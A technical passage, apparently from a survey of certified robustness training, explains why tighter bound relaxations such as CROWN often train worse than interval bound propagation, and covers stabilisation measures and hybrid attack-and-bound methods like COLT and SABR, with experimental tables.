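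Suppose this output is a margin and other parts of the loss favour a larger w. Increasing w from −0.01 to 0.01 then raises the certified loss from 0.31 to 0.69. The gradient does not indicate this jump beforehand, because the bound is constant to the left of it.

The hBox bound jumps where a unit becomes stable. Suppose two units both receive x + w and one output is subtracted from the other, so the difference is always zero. While the units are unstable, hBox lets each output vary independently between 0 and 1 + w, so its lower bound on the difference is −1 − w. At w = 1 both units become always active, hBox switches to their exact linear relation, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. At w = 0.9, a small increase in w would make the bound exact, but the slope is −1, so gradient ascent on the bound lowers w instead. The bound then reaches zero only at w = −1, where both units are always inactive.

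IBP has no such jumps, since it only adds, multiplies and applies ReLUs to its bounds. DeepZ has none either, because the slope of its lines, u/(u − l), tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, so the lines converge to the exact function as the unit becomes stable.

To see whether jumps occur in real training, Jovanović and colleagues measured the loss of a five-layer MNIST network at 500 closely spaced points along its gradient direction for each of 100 images. With hBox, jumps were common early in training, when many ReLUs switch between stable and unstable, and became rarer later. With CROWN, they were more common later, because more units stayed unstable. The finished networks had few jumps under the relaxation used to train them, but their certified accuracy was still low. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that jumps earlier in training had caused the damage.

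### Bounds of high degree

Continuity cannot explain the poor result of DeepZ. For this, Jovanović and colleagues propose a second property, sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. In the example with one ReLU, the slope of DeepZ's lower line is (w + 1)/2, and the lowest input of the unit is w − 1. The bound is therefore

1 + (w + 1)(w − 1)/2 = (1 + w²)/2.

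This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0, while the IBP bound is constant at 1. The curve comes from multiplying two quantities that both depend on w.

In a deep network, these products accumulate across layers. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ along the gradient, the output bounds can be written as ratios of two polynomials in δ. Sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur in these polynomials. For IBP it is 1, because each later layer only sums the previous bounds with fixed weights, and each ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with zero. The sensitivity of hBox is also 1.

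For DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) contains δ in the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying it by the unit's input gives degree 2. The next layer adds up as many as M such fractions, where M is the number of units per layer, and a sum of fractions needs a common denominator:

1/(2 + δ) + 1/(3 + δ) = (5 + 2δ) / ((2 + δ)(3 + δ)).

The degree can therefore rise to 2M. Every further ReLU layer can triple it, because the slope now has up to twice the degree of the input it multiplies, and the linear layer after it can again multiply it by M. With B such further pairs of layers, the sensitivity is

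2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹.

For four hidden layers of 400 units, B is 3 and the formula gives about 1.4 trillion. The figure for CROWN-IBP is about 51 billion, because it takes its slopes from IBP intervals, whose degree stays at 1, and so avoids the repeated factor of 3.

These numbers are upper limits on the degree, and many of the terms may be negligible, but they show that the bound can have far more local optima than IBP's, which is piecewise linear in δ. Only unstable units contribute such slopes, and fewer units are unstable at a small radius. Jumps should also be rarer there, so both properties fit the finding that the paradox grows with the radius.

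Jovanović and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the bounds of tiny random networks. In one network, CROWN's bound had a higher maximum than IBP's, but the ascent crossed a jump in the bound and ended at a lower value. In another, DeepZ's bound was above IBP's along the whole line, but the ascent stopped at a poor local maximum. They chose these networks from a larger set because they showed the effect most clearly, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

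Sungyoon Lee and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2021. As Balauca and colleagues summarise it, the important property is smoothness, meaning that the loss varies little along the training path. The theory assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption because they have jumps. The theory can therefore explain only two of the five relaxations, IBP and DeepZ.

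Continuity and sensitivity distinguish IBP from the other four relaxations, but they do not explain which of those four train better networks. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it trained better networks than DeepZ, which is only sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP's lower degree may be the reason.

### Tests with altered relaxations

The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one property. Jovanović and colleagues therefore built artificial versions of IBP that differ mainly in the number of jumps. One widens the interval by a constant ω on each side before every ReLU layer. The others widen it by an amount that varies between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which makes them always tighter than the first version but discontinuous. A parameter F sets the number of teeth per unit of length. The table gives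 the average certified accuracy over four runs on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| ω | Continuous | Sawtooth, F = 1 | Sawtooth, F = 100 | Sawtooth, F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

This experiment is the most direct evidence that discontinuity by itself can ruin training. At ω = 2, the version with the most jumps learned nothing useful, although it is strictly tighter than the continuous one. When the jumps are few or very small, they do no harm, and the tighter bound has a slight advantage. But the jumps are artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how much of CROWN's deficit comes from its own jumps.

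Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations. They generated all suitable combinations of upper and lower lines for inactive, active and unstable units, and discarded those that were invalid or clearly worse than another. They then trained the two MNIST networks with the remaining combinations, none of which did better than IBP.

The one-ReLU example shows why the discontinuity is hard to repair. CROWN's jump at w = 0 disappears if the lower line is always h = x + w for an unstable unit. But the bound then jumps at w = −1, where the unit becomes inactive, and it drops from 1 to −1, twice as far as before. Using the same line for inactive units removes this jump too, but the bound then equals w everywhere, which makes it useless for units that are far from active. At w = −3, for example, the bound is −3, while the true output is always 1.

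### How IBP training makes IBP tight

The tightness scores in the first table come from a network that had no certified training. After training with IBP, the order changes, and IBP goes from the loosest bound to one of the two tightest. On the convolutional network trained this way for ε = 0.3, IBP certifies 86.8% of the images and CROWN-IBP 64.9%, while CROWN and DeepZ each certify less than 47%.

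Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this change with a quantity they call propagation tightness. They first define it for linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. If the layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and every input varies by ε, the smallest box that contains all outputs has the radius

|W₂W₁| ε,

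where ε stands for a vector with this entry for every input. IBP takes absolute values in each layer and obtains the radius

|W₂| |W₁| ε.

For each output, propagation tightness is the first radius divided by the second. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if the IBP box is far too large.

Without its ReLUs, the two-unit network from the first section adds x₁ + t·x₂ and x₁ − t·x₂ to get 2x₁. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], this output has radius 2, but the IBP radius is 2 + 2t. The tightness is therefore 1/(1 + t), or 0.5 at t = 1. The single gradient step on the IBP loss in the previous section lowered t to 0.18, which raised the tightness to 0.85.

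Mao and colleagues show that, at initialisation, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, because random weights mostly cancel. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n products, one for each hidden unit. With random signs, the sum is typically of order √n, while IBP adds the absolute values and gets a total of order n. For 100 hidden units and normally distributed weights, the tightness is only about 0.13, and each further layer lowers it again. They also prove that IBP training raises tightness.

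They also determine when IBP is exact for every input box, a property they call propagation invariance. A two-layer linear network has this property only if an input's contributions to an output through different hidden units never have opposite signs. If no weight is zero, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four input-output connections determine the sign of the fourth. One output can't be x₁ + x₂ while another is x₁ − x₂, for example. In a d × d product of the two weight matrices, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 199 of 10,000 for d = 100. Weights of zero allow more freedom, since a hidden unit can then carry a single input.

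For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues define a local version of tightness. They fix every unit in the phase it has for a given image and compare the two radii for a very small box, in which the network is linear. In their experiments, IBP training raised local tightness almost to 1, while methods that don't use IBP barely changed it. Methods that combine IBP with attacks raised it less than pure IBP training did, but produced better networks. Making networks wider improved the best certified accuracies, but making them deeper did not.

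Mao and colleagues explain how a loose bound can become a good certifier and why this lowers clean accuracy. They don't explain why gradient descent works poorly with tighter bounds, but they show that a robust network doesn't need near-exact IBP bounds, since the methods that left IBP less tight did better.

### Penalties on the gap

The tightness regularisers of Zhu and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, keep the relaxation fixed and train the network so that the relaxation is tighter on it. They penalise the difference between the relaxed bound and the real network's margin at the relaxed network's worst input. That margin cannot be lower than the true minimum, and the relaxed bound cannot be higher, so the difference is at least as large as the true gap. If the difference is zero, the relaxation is exact. Penalising the true gap directly would require the true minimum, which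 no known method can compute efficiently.

The difference in margins can be small even when the relaxed solution has large errors inside the network. For instance, it may assign a negative output to a ReLU, which no real network can produce. This is why the variant that compares the inputs of hidden ReLUs works better. The penalty also doesn't guarantee a better certificate, since the two margins can fall together while their difference shrinks. Training therefore has to raise the certified bound as well.

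The gains in certified accuracy from these penalties support the older view that a loose bound restricts the network more than necessary. They don't test the effect of continuity or sensitivity, because the relaxation stays the same. Zhu and colleagues accept that IBP trains much more robust networks for large l-infinity perturbations. They consider other relaxations useful mainly where IBP has difficulty, such as l2 perturbations of convolutional networks.

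### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues keep the tight bound and change the loss surface. In Gaussian loss smoothing, training minimises the average loss over random changes to the weights θ,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e),

where e has independent, normally distributed entries with standard deviation σ. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable any number of times, provided that L does not grow extremely fast. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, its slope is also limited. Local minima become shallower.

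In the one-ReLU example, CROWN's bound is flat at w = −0.1, just before the drop. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 gives the bound a slope of about −2.3 there, so the gradient now shows that increasing w is harmful.

σ is hard to choose. Too small a value leaves the jumps and local minima in place, and too large a value also removes or shifts the minimum that training should find. On a small MNIST network, Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss along one direction for several values of σ. A poor local minimum was still visible at σ = 10⁻⁶ and gone at 5 · 10⁻⁵, and the curve was almost flat at 5 · 10⁻⁴. Yet training worked best with σ between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so such plots are a poor guide to the right value.

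Nobody can compute the average over all weight changes exactly, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. The first, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), needs no gradients of the bound. It draws random directions, evaluates the loss a small step forwards and backwards along each, and adds up the directions in proportion to the differences. With 256 evaluations per step, it explores 128 directions, while even the small three-layer network has more than 5,000 weights. To save time, training starts from an adversarially trained network. These are the certified accuracies for the three-layer network:

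| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in all four rows, as one would expect if CROWN's loss surface had been hindering its training. The different starting point may also have helped CROWN. Ordinary IBP training still does better than CROWN with PGPE at the two large radii, and at 8/255 PGPE made CROWN slightly worse.

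PGPE can also train on bounds that have no usable gradient. Balauca and colleagues used it with α-CROWN, limited to one step of slope optimisation, on a network with about 1,100 weights. Certified accuracy rose from 85.00% with CROWN to 85.15%, but each pass through the data took more than three times as much computation.

The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it doesn't remove discontinuities. In the one-ReLU example, CROWN's bound has slope 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so their average can't be negative. At w = −0.1, RGS gives about +0.16 on average, whereas the smoothed bound's slope there is −2.3. Since averaging gradients doesn't account for jumps, any benefit of RGS must come from something else, perhaps from evening out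 the many small bends of a sensitive bound.

RGS made it possible to train larger networks with CROWN. MTL-IBP is one of the strongest methods that combine IBP bounds with attacks. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 281,000 weights | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| | CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
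| | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| Five layers, 1.25 million weights | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN-7, 17.2 million weights | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |

On the smaller five-layer network, CROWN already beats IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, so the paradox does not appear here. RGS adds less than two points, so tightness explains most of CROWN's lead over IBP in this table. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, because errors in the bounds can grow exponentially with depth.

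At large radii, RGS was not enough for CROWN to match IBP. On the five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the finished IBP network raised CROWN's result to 29.25%. So good weights for CROWN exist, but training from the usual starting point did not reach them, even with smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii also require the strong regularisation that IBP provides. They consider it unknown whether discontinuity, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

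### When a tighter bound is worth its price

Training the smaller five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with CROWN and RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours, going by the reported time per pass. IBP takes one hour for the same network, and MTL-IBP takes a little over three. RGS only doubles the training time, and most of the remaining difference comes from computing CROWN's bounds. With PGPE, a single pass through the CIFAR-10 data would take an estimated 48 GPU-hours.

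For most purposes it is better to use the computation for a larger network than for a tighter bound. CNN-7 is too large to train with CROWN, but with MTL-IBP it reaches a certified accuracy of 63.24%, four points above the best CROWN-trained network in the table, and its clean accuracy is six points higher. A tight bound makes more sense when the radius is small and the network has to stay small, for example in an embedded medical device. Someone who trains such a network once and uses it for years may find one to three points of certified accuracy worth a few hundred GPU-hours.

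For large radii, the evidence favours IBP. De Palma still described it in 2026 as the most successful choice for training on a relaxation alone. The usual CROWN-IBP schedule, which begins with the tighter bound and ends with IBP, is a compromise that takes little computation. In the tests of Jovanović and colleagues, it raised certified accuracy from plain IBP's 74.0% to 77.9% on the fully connected MNIST network, and from 29.0% to 30.3% on CIFAR-10. It made no real difference on the convolutional MNIST network (86.6% against 86.8%) and was about a percentage point worse on FashionMNIST with the same architecture.

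## Keeping training stable while the bounds are loose

IBP's loss is continuous, but training on it often fails from a standard initialization because the bounds are extremely loose while the weights are random. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on IBP bounds alone frequently diverges. Most remedies either limit how much the intervals grow or keep the perturbation radius small until the weights have adapted.

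### How the intervals grow

Take a unit with n inputs, each with an interval of radius r. IBP gives the unit a radius of r times the sum of its absolute weights. He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, draws the starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/n). The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the layer multiplies the radius by about

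n · √(2/π) · √(2/n) = 2√(n/π),

which is 11.3 for 100 inputs.

The ReLU then halves the width of an interval centred at zero, from [−r, r] to [0, r]. It also halves the width of other intervals on average, because random weights make the centres c and −c equally likely. Two intervals with these centres and radius r have a combined width of 4r before the ReLU and 2r after it.

Each layer with its ReLU therefore widens the intervals by a factor of about 5.6, and five layers widen them by a factor of about 5,700. An input radius of 8/255 grows to about 180, while the real activations stay roughly the same size, as He initialisation is designed to ensure.

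When the bounds are loose, the certified loss can start in the hundreds. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a certified loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.30 at any radius, so gradient descent can lower the loss a great deal by making the scores independent of the image.

Shi, Wang and colleagues measured the growth per layer for several initialisations in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). The input counts come from layers in their CNN-7, from the first convolution to the hidden fully connected layer.

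| Initialisation | 27 inputs | 576 inputs | 1,152 inputs | 32,768 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| He (normal) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Adapted to IBP | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialisation, and the first CROWN-IBP experiments used Xavier.

### Starting weights for interval bounds

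The initialisation that Shi and colleagues propose, in the last row of the table, draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so the layer doubles the radius and the ReLU halves it. For 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.025, compared with 0.141 for He initialisation.

Smaller weights also shrink the activations. If the biases are zero, dividing a layer's weights by 5.6 divides both the intervals and the activations by 5.6. The new initialisation therefore keeps the loss manageable, but it does not narrow the intervals relative to the activations. Shi and colleagues suspect that the smaller activations can harm early training, when the radius is still small. In their ablation, the initialisation improved certified accuracy only in combination with other measures. They found it more useful in deeper networks, where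 the intervals grow more.

### Clean epochs and a rising radius

Certified training usually begins with a warm-up at ε = 0. All intervals then have zero width, and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. In the ramp-up that follows, ε rises gradually to its target, so the network only ever has to adapt to a slightly larger radius than before. (Some papers call both phases warm-up.)

Plain IBP needs the ramp-up. Without it, none of the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that always answers "one" would score the same, because that is the share of ones in the test set.

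The evidence for a long clean phase is weaker. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs (passes through the training data), including about 160 clean epochs and 1,600 of ramp-up. Shi and colleagues used one clean epoch, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. On MNIST, they used no clean epochs. In their ramp-up, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter and then linearly, so it stays small for longer.

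The right ramp-up length depends on the task. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on TinyImageNet for 80 epochs and got almost the same certified accuracy with a 10-epoch ramp-up (17.55%) as with a 20-epoch one (17.64%). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 31.19% with a 20-epoch ramp-up and 34.42% with an 80-epoch one, but the second run was also longer overall (160 epochs instead of 70).

The learning rate should stay constant until ε has reached its target. Gowal and colleagues and Shi and colleagues lower it only afterwards. So does *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a library that reimplements the main certified training methods.

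### Moving from the clean loss to the certified loss

Gowal and colleagues give the clean loss a weight κ, which they lower during the ramp-up. This weight makes the network less likely to collapse to constant predictions. For example, if a ten-class network has a clean loss of 0.5 and a certified loss of 3.5, its training loss with κ = 0 is 3.5, and a collapse would reduce it to 2.30. With κ = 0.5 the training loss is 2.0, so a collapse would increase it to 2.30.

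Zhang and colleagues compared three schedules for κ, using the largest architecture of Gowal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the clean and certified accuracies were:

| κ during the ramp-up | IBP, clean / certified | CROWN-IBP, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 40.59% / 28.78% | 45.98% / 33.06% |
| from 1 to 0 | 41.57% / 29.19% | 44.73% / 32.24% |
| from 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% / 27.32% | 54.53% / 30.45% |

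The final value matters most here. Ending at 0.5 instead of 0 raises clean accuracy by nine to ten points and lowers certified accuracy by about two.

The starting value matters more when the schedule is short. Zhang and colleagues also trained a range of smaller networks, with ramp-ups of 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 60 on MNIST. With κ = 0 throughout and a short ramp-up, IBP did not converge reliably on all of them. The loss used by Shi and colleagues has no κ, and neither do the losses of several later methods. Kaulen and colleagues consider this omission a mistake.

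### Moving from CROWN-IBP to IBP

In CROWN-IBP, lowering β from 1 to 0 stabilises the start of training because the tighter bound has the most weight while the IBP bounds are loosest. In tests with short schedules, CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP at every ramp-up length.

Zhang and colleagues later switch to IBP because they suspect that linear relaxations restrict the network too much at large radii. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong and colleagues' method while increasing ε from 0 to 0.3. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 it fell slightly while the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the certified error rose much less.

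Leaving β at 1 can work better at small radii. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.39% with β = 1 throughout and 51.72% with the usual schedule. However, the version with β = 1 needs a separate bound for each class, and with loss fusion it reached only 39.56%.

### Penalties on interval width and inactive units

IBP training also tends to switch units off. If a unit's input is negative over the whole box, its output is zero and adds no width to the next layer, whereas an always-active unit passes on its full width. Inactive units therefore tighten the bounds, but a unit that is inactive for every image contributes nothing to the classification and receives no gradient that could reactivate it. Shi and colleagues found more inactive units when the ramp-up was shorter.

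They add two penalties during the ramp-up. The first limits the growth of the intervals. If Δ₀ is the average width of the input intervals and Δᵢ the average width in layer i, the penalty for this layer is proportional to

max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ).

With τ set to 0.5, the penalty applies only when the layer's intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The formula also suggests why the adapted initialisation helps. If the intervals have grown 5,700 times, Δ₀/Δᵢ is close to zero and the penalty is almost flat, so its gradient does little to narrow them.

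The second penalty balances active and inactive units. For each layer, it adds up the interval centres of the always-active units and compares the total with that of the always-inactive units, ignoring signs. The penalty applies when the ratio of the two totals is below 0.5 or above 2, so it would apply to totals of 10 and 40, whose ratio is 0.25. A similar term compares how much the two groups contribute to the variance of the centres.

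Both penalties have the weight λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), which falls to zero by the end of the ramp-up. On CIFAR-10, values of λ₀ from 0.1 to 2 gave certified accuracies between 33.1% and 34.6%, so the method does not require precise tuning. The penalties increase the time per epoch by about a sixth while they are active.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's input over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a trainable scale and shift. In certified training, the mean and standard deviation come from the unperturbed images. Once these are fixed, normalisation is a linear operation, so IBP can propagate intervals through it.

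Batch normalisation counteracts the loss of active units by moving the intervals' centres towards zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shi and colleagues, 90.6% of the units were inactive without batch normalisation and 75.9% with it. Subtracting the mean alone left 84.7% inactive, and dividing by the standard deviation alone left 80.4% inactive.

Earlier networks had batch normalisation after only some layers. The following ablation uses CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 160-epoch schedule. All figures are averages over five runs, and certified accuracy is computed with IBP alone.

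| Batch normalisation | Adapted initialisation | Width penalty | Balance penalty | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Convolutions only | no | no | no | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Every hidden layer | no | no | no | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | no | no | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | yes | no | 46.92% | 33.26% |
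| Every hidden layer | yes | no | yes | 46.71% | 33.54% |
| Every hidden layer | no | yes | yes | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | yes | yes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

More than half of the total gain comes from normalising the one hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs and is where the intervals grow most. The complete recipe took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, whereas an earlier CROWN-IBP network needed 2,000 epochs and about 58 GPU-hours to reach 33.38%.

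Batch normalisation helps CROWN-IBP, but the other measures make no significant difference. Shi and colleagues point out that CROWN-IBP's bounds are already tighter and that it is exact for always-active units as well as inactive ones, so training with it is less likely to switch units off.

Mao and colleagues found two common faults in published code. Some programs split batches that were too large for the GPU's memory and computed the statistics separately for each part. Others used the current batch's statistics for the clean loss but long-term averages for the attack and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. *CTBENCH* computes the statistics once from the full batch and uses them for both losses and the attack.

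### l1 regularisation and a larger training radius

l1 regularisation narrows the intervals, but Mao and colleagues use it mainly against overfitting, after finding that networks trained with published settings often did much better on the training images than on new ones. They increase its weight until the two accuracies roughly match. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their complete set of changes raised certified accuracy from the published 52.85% to 55.99%. They also retuned other settings and used a stronger verifier, so l1 regularisation accounts for only part of this gain.

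Training at a larger radius than the one to be certified can also reduce overfitting. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The network trained at 0.2 had the best certified accuracy at 0.1, and the one trained at 0.4 was best at both 0.2 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained at a radius 10% above the target, but Shi and colleagues found this made little difference.

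### Signs of failure and what to try

To detect problems early, it helps to record the clean loss, the certified loss, the average interval width in each layer, the shares of active and inactive units, and how often the network predicts each class.

Very wide intervals are normal in the first few epochs, even in runs that succeed, but intervals that then fail to narrow are a warning sign. Clean accuracy can improve even while the bounds stay too wide. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 experiment at 4/255 in which the clean error quickly fell to about 20%, but the certified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. The first remedy to try is the adapted initialisation together with the width penalty. If that is not enough, CROWN-IBP provides tighter bounds for the ramp-up.

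**Units that never activate.** The important measure is how many units are inactive for every image in a large sample. If this number keeps rising during the ramp-up, the remedies are batch normalisation after every hidden layer, the balance penalty and a slower ramp-up. A high share of inactive units is not a failure in itself, since the best network in the ablation had 76%.

**Constant predictions.** The network predicts the same class for nearly every image, and the loss settles near the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Many units may no longer receive a gradient by this point, so it is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the collapse, then raise ε more slowly and keep κ higher. A certified loss well above that logarithm during the ramp-up is an early warning of collapse, especially if κ is already close to zero.

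The certified loss normally increases somewhat with the radius ε, but a sudden jump suggests that ε is growing faster than the weights can adapt. The obvious remedy is a longer ramp-up with a slow start. Limiting the size of the gradient, as Shi and colleagues do, also prevents a single bad batch from undoing earlier progress. With CROWN-IBP, the cause may instead be a discontinuity in the bound, in which case lowering β earlier is worth trying.

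## Combining attacks with bounds in the training loss

Even when IBP training runs smoothly, it lowers clean accuracy a lot, partly because the IBP loss overstates the worst-case loss. On the two-unit network from the first section, the IBP loss is 1.701, while the true worst-case loss is 0.474. Gradient descent reduces this excess as well as the true loss, even where reducing the excess weakens weights that help distinguish the classes.

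The attack loss, by contrast, can understate the worst case. On the two-unit network, it also does not depend on t, the weight that makes the bounds loose, so adversarial training leaves the network as hard to certify as before.

The ReLUs of CIFAR-10 networks that Müller and colleagues trained for a perturbation radius of 2/255 show both faults. After IBP training, only 1.2% of the ReLUs are unstable, but 26.2% are active on unperturbed images, and inactive units pass nothing on to the next layer. After PGD training, 36.5% are active, but 65.5% are unstable according to interval arithmetic. Since 2020, several methods have combined an attack and a bound in the same loss to train networks that fall between these two extremes.

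### Why the loss need not be a valid bound

Most of these combined losses can be smaller than the true worst-case loss. As with the mixture of Gowal and colleagues, the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier computes new bounds from the trained weights over the full box. However, the verifier may prove fewer images robust if the training loss understated the worst case.

If branch and bound will check the finished network, training only has to tighten the bounds enough for the search to finish within its time limit, even if IBP itself still can't prove robustness.

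### COLT and IBP-R

COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev published in 2020, attacks the network's hidden layers instead of its input. It passes the input box through the first layers using the DeepZ relaxation to get a region containing every output they can produce from that box. An attack then searches this region for the point where the remaining layers have the highest loss, and training lowers the loss at the point it finds. COLT repeats this process layer by layer.

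On the two-unit network, the DeepZ region for the hidden layer contains the point (1.5, 1.5), where the margin is −0.5. This equals the relaxed bound because only a linear layer follows. If more ReLU layers followed, the attack would run through the real layers without adding relaxation error. The resulting loss can be too high because the region contains points that no image produces, or too low because the attack can miss the worst point.

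IBP-R, from 2022, attacks the input over a larger box than the one to be certified. For a target of 2/255, the attack radius is 4.2/255. Its loss is the attack loss plus a penalty on the area of the triangle relaxations, computed from interval bounds. For the two-unit network with a general t, both units have inputs between −(1 + t) and 1 + t, so the two triangles have a total area of (1 + t)². This area falls from 4 to 1 as t goes from 1 to 0, so the penalty makes the network easier to certify even though it contains no bound on the margin. The ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues also uses the product of lower and upper bounds that determines each triangle's area.

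COLT and IBP-R do well when the radius is small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached a clean accuracy of 78.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.5%, and IBP-R reached 78.2% and 62.0%, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP training at the time. But at 8/255, COLT and IBP-R had certified accuracies of only 27.5% and 27.9%, compared with 35.0% for IBP.

At 8/255, the COLT network was less robust than the IBP network as well as harder to certify, so the verifier does not explain COLT's result. When Müller and colleagues checked the published networks with their own branch-and-bound verifier, the COLT network withstood its attacks on only 31.8% of the images, while the verifier proved the IBP network robust on 35.3%.

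### SABR

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), by Müller and colleagues, runs IBP on a small box around an attack point, which an eight-step PGD attack finds in the full box. The small box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1. Its centre is the attack point, moved inwards just far enough for the small box to fit inside the full one. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the IBP bounds on the margins.

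On the two-unit network, the attack finds the input (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.1 and its centre moves to (0.9, 0), so x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Each hidden unit's input is then between 0.7 and 1.1, and the IBP bound on the margin is

2.5 − 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.30,

which gives a loss of 0.554. The true minimum is still 0.5, because the small box contains the worst input. The error of the bound has shrunk from 2 to 0.2.

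Here the error shrinks in proportion to the box. In a trained network it usually shrinks faster, because more ReLUs are inactive than active. Suppose that 80% of the intervals entering a ReLU layer have their centres spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the other 20% between 0 and 1. If every interval has radius δ, the average radius after the ReLU is

0.15δ² + 0.2δ.

For δ = 1 this is 0.35, and for δ = 0.1 it is 0.0215, about a sixteenth as much. A small box leaves most inactive units inactive, so they add no width, whereas a large box makes them unstable. The effect compounds over layers. Müller and colleagues found that the loss in their IBP and SABR networks grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box.

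A smaller error also reduces the conflict with accuracy. One measure of this conflict is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the training loss and the clean loss, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05. In the SABR network, 35.9% of the ReLUs are active on unperturbed images, almost as many as after PGD training, and only 3.7% are unstable.

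The position of the small box matters a great deal. Müller and colleagues trained networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and different ways of choosing the centre, and tested them on the first 1,000 images:

| Centre of the small box | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack point, moved inwards | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD attack point, not moved | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Point from a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
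| Unperturbed image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Without an attack, the loss barely reflects the inputs on which the network is most likely to fail, and certified accuracy drops by more than half. In the second row, the small box can extend beyond the full one, which makes training slightly stricter. Replacing IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound lowered certified accuracy to 56.7%, which is consistent with the paradox of certified training.

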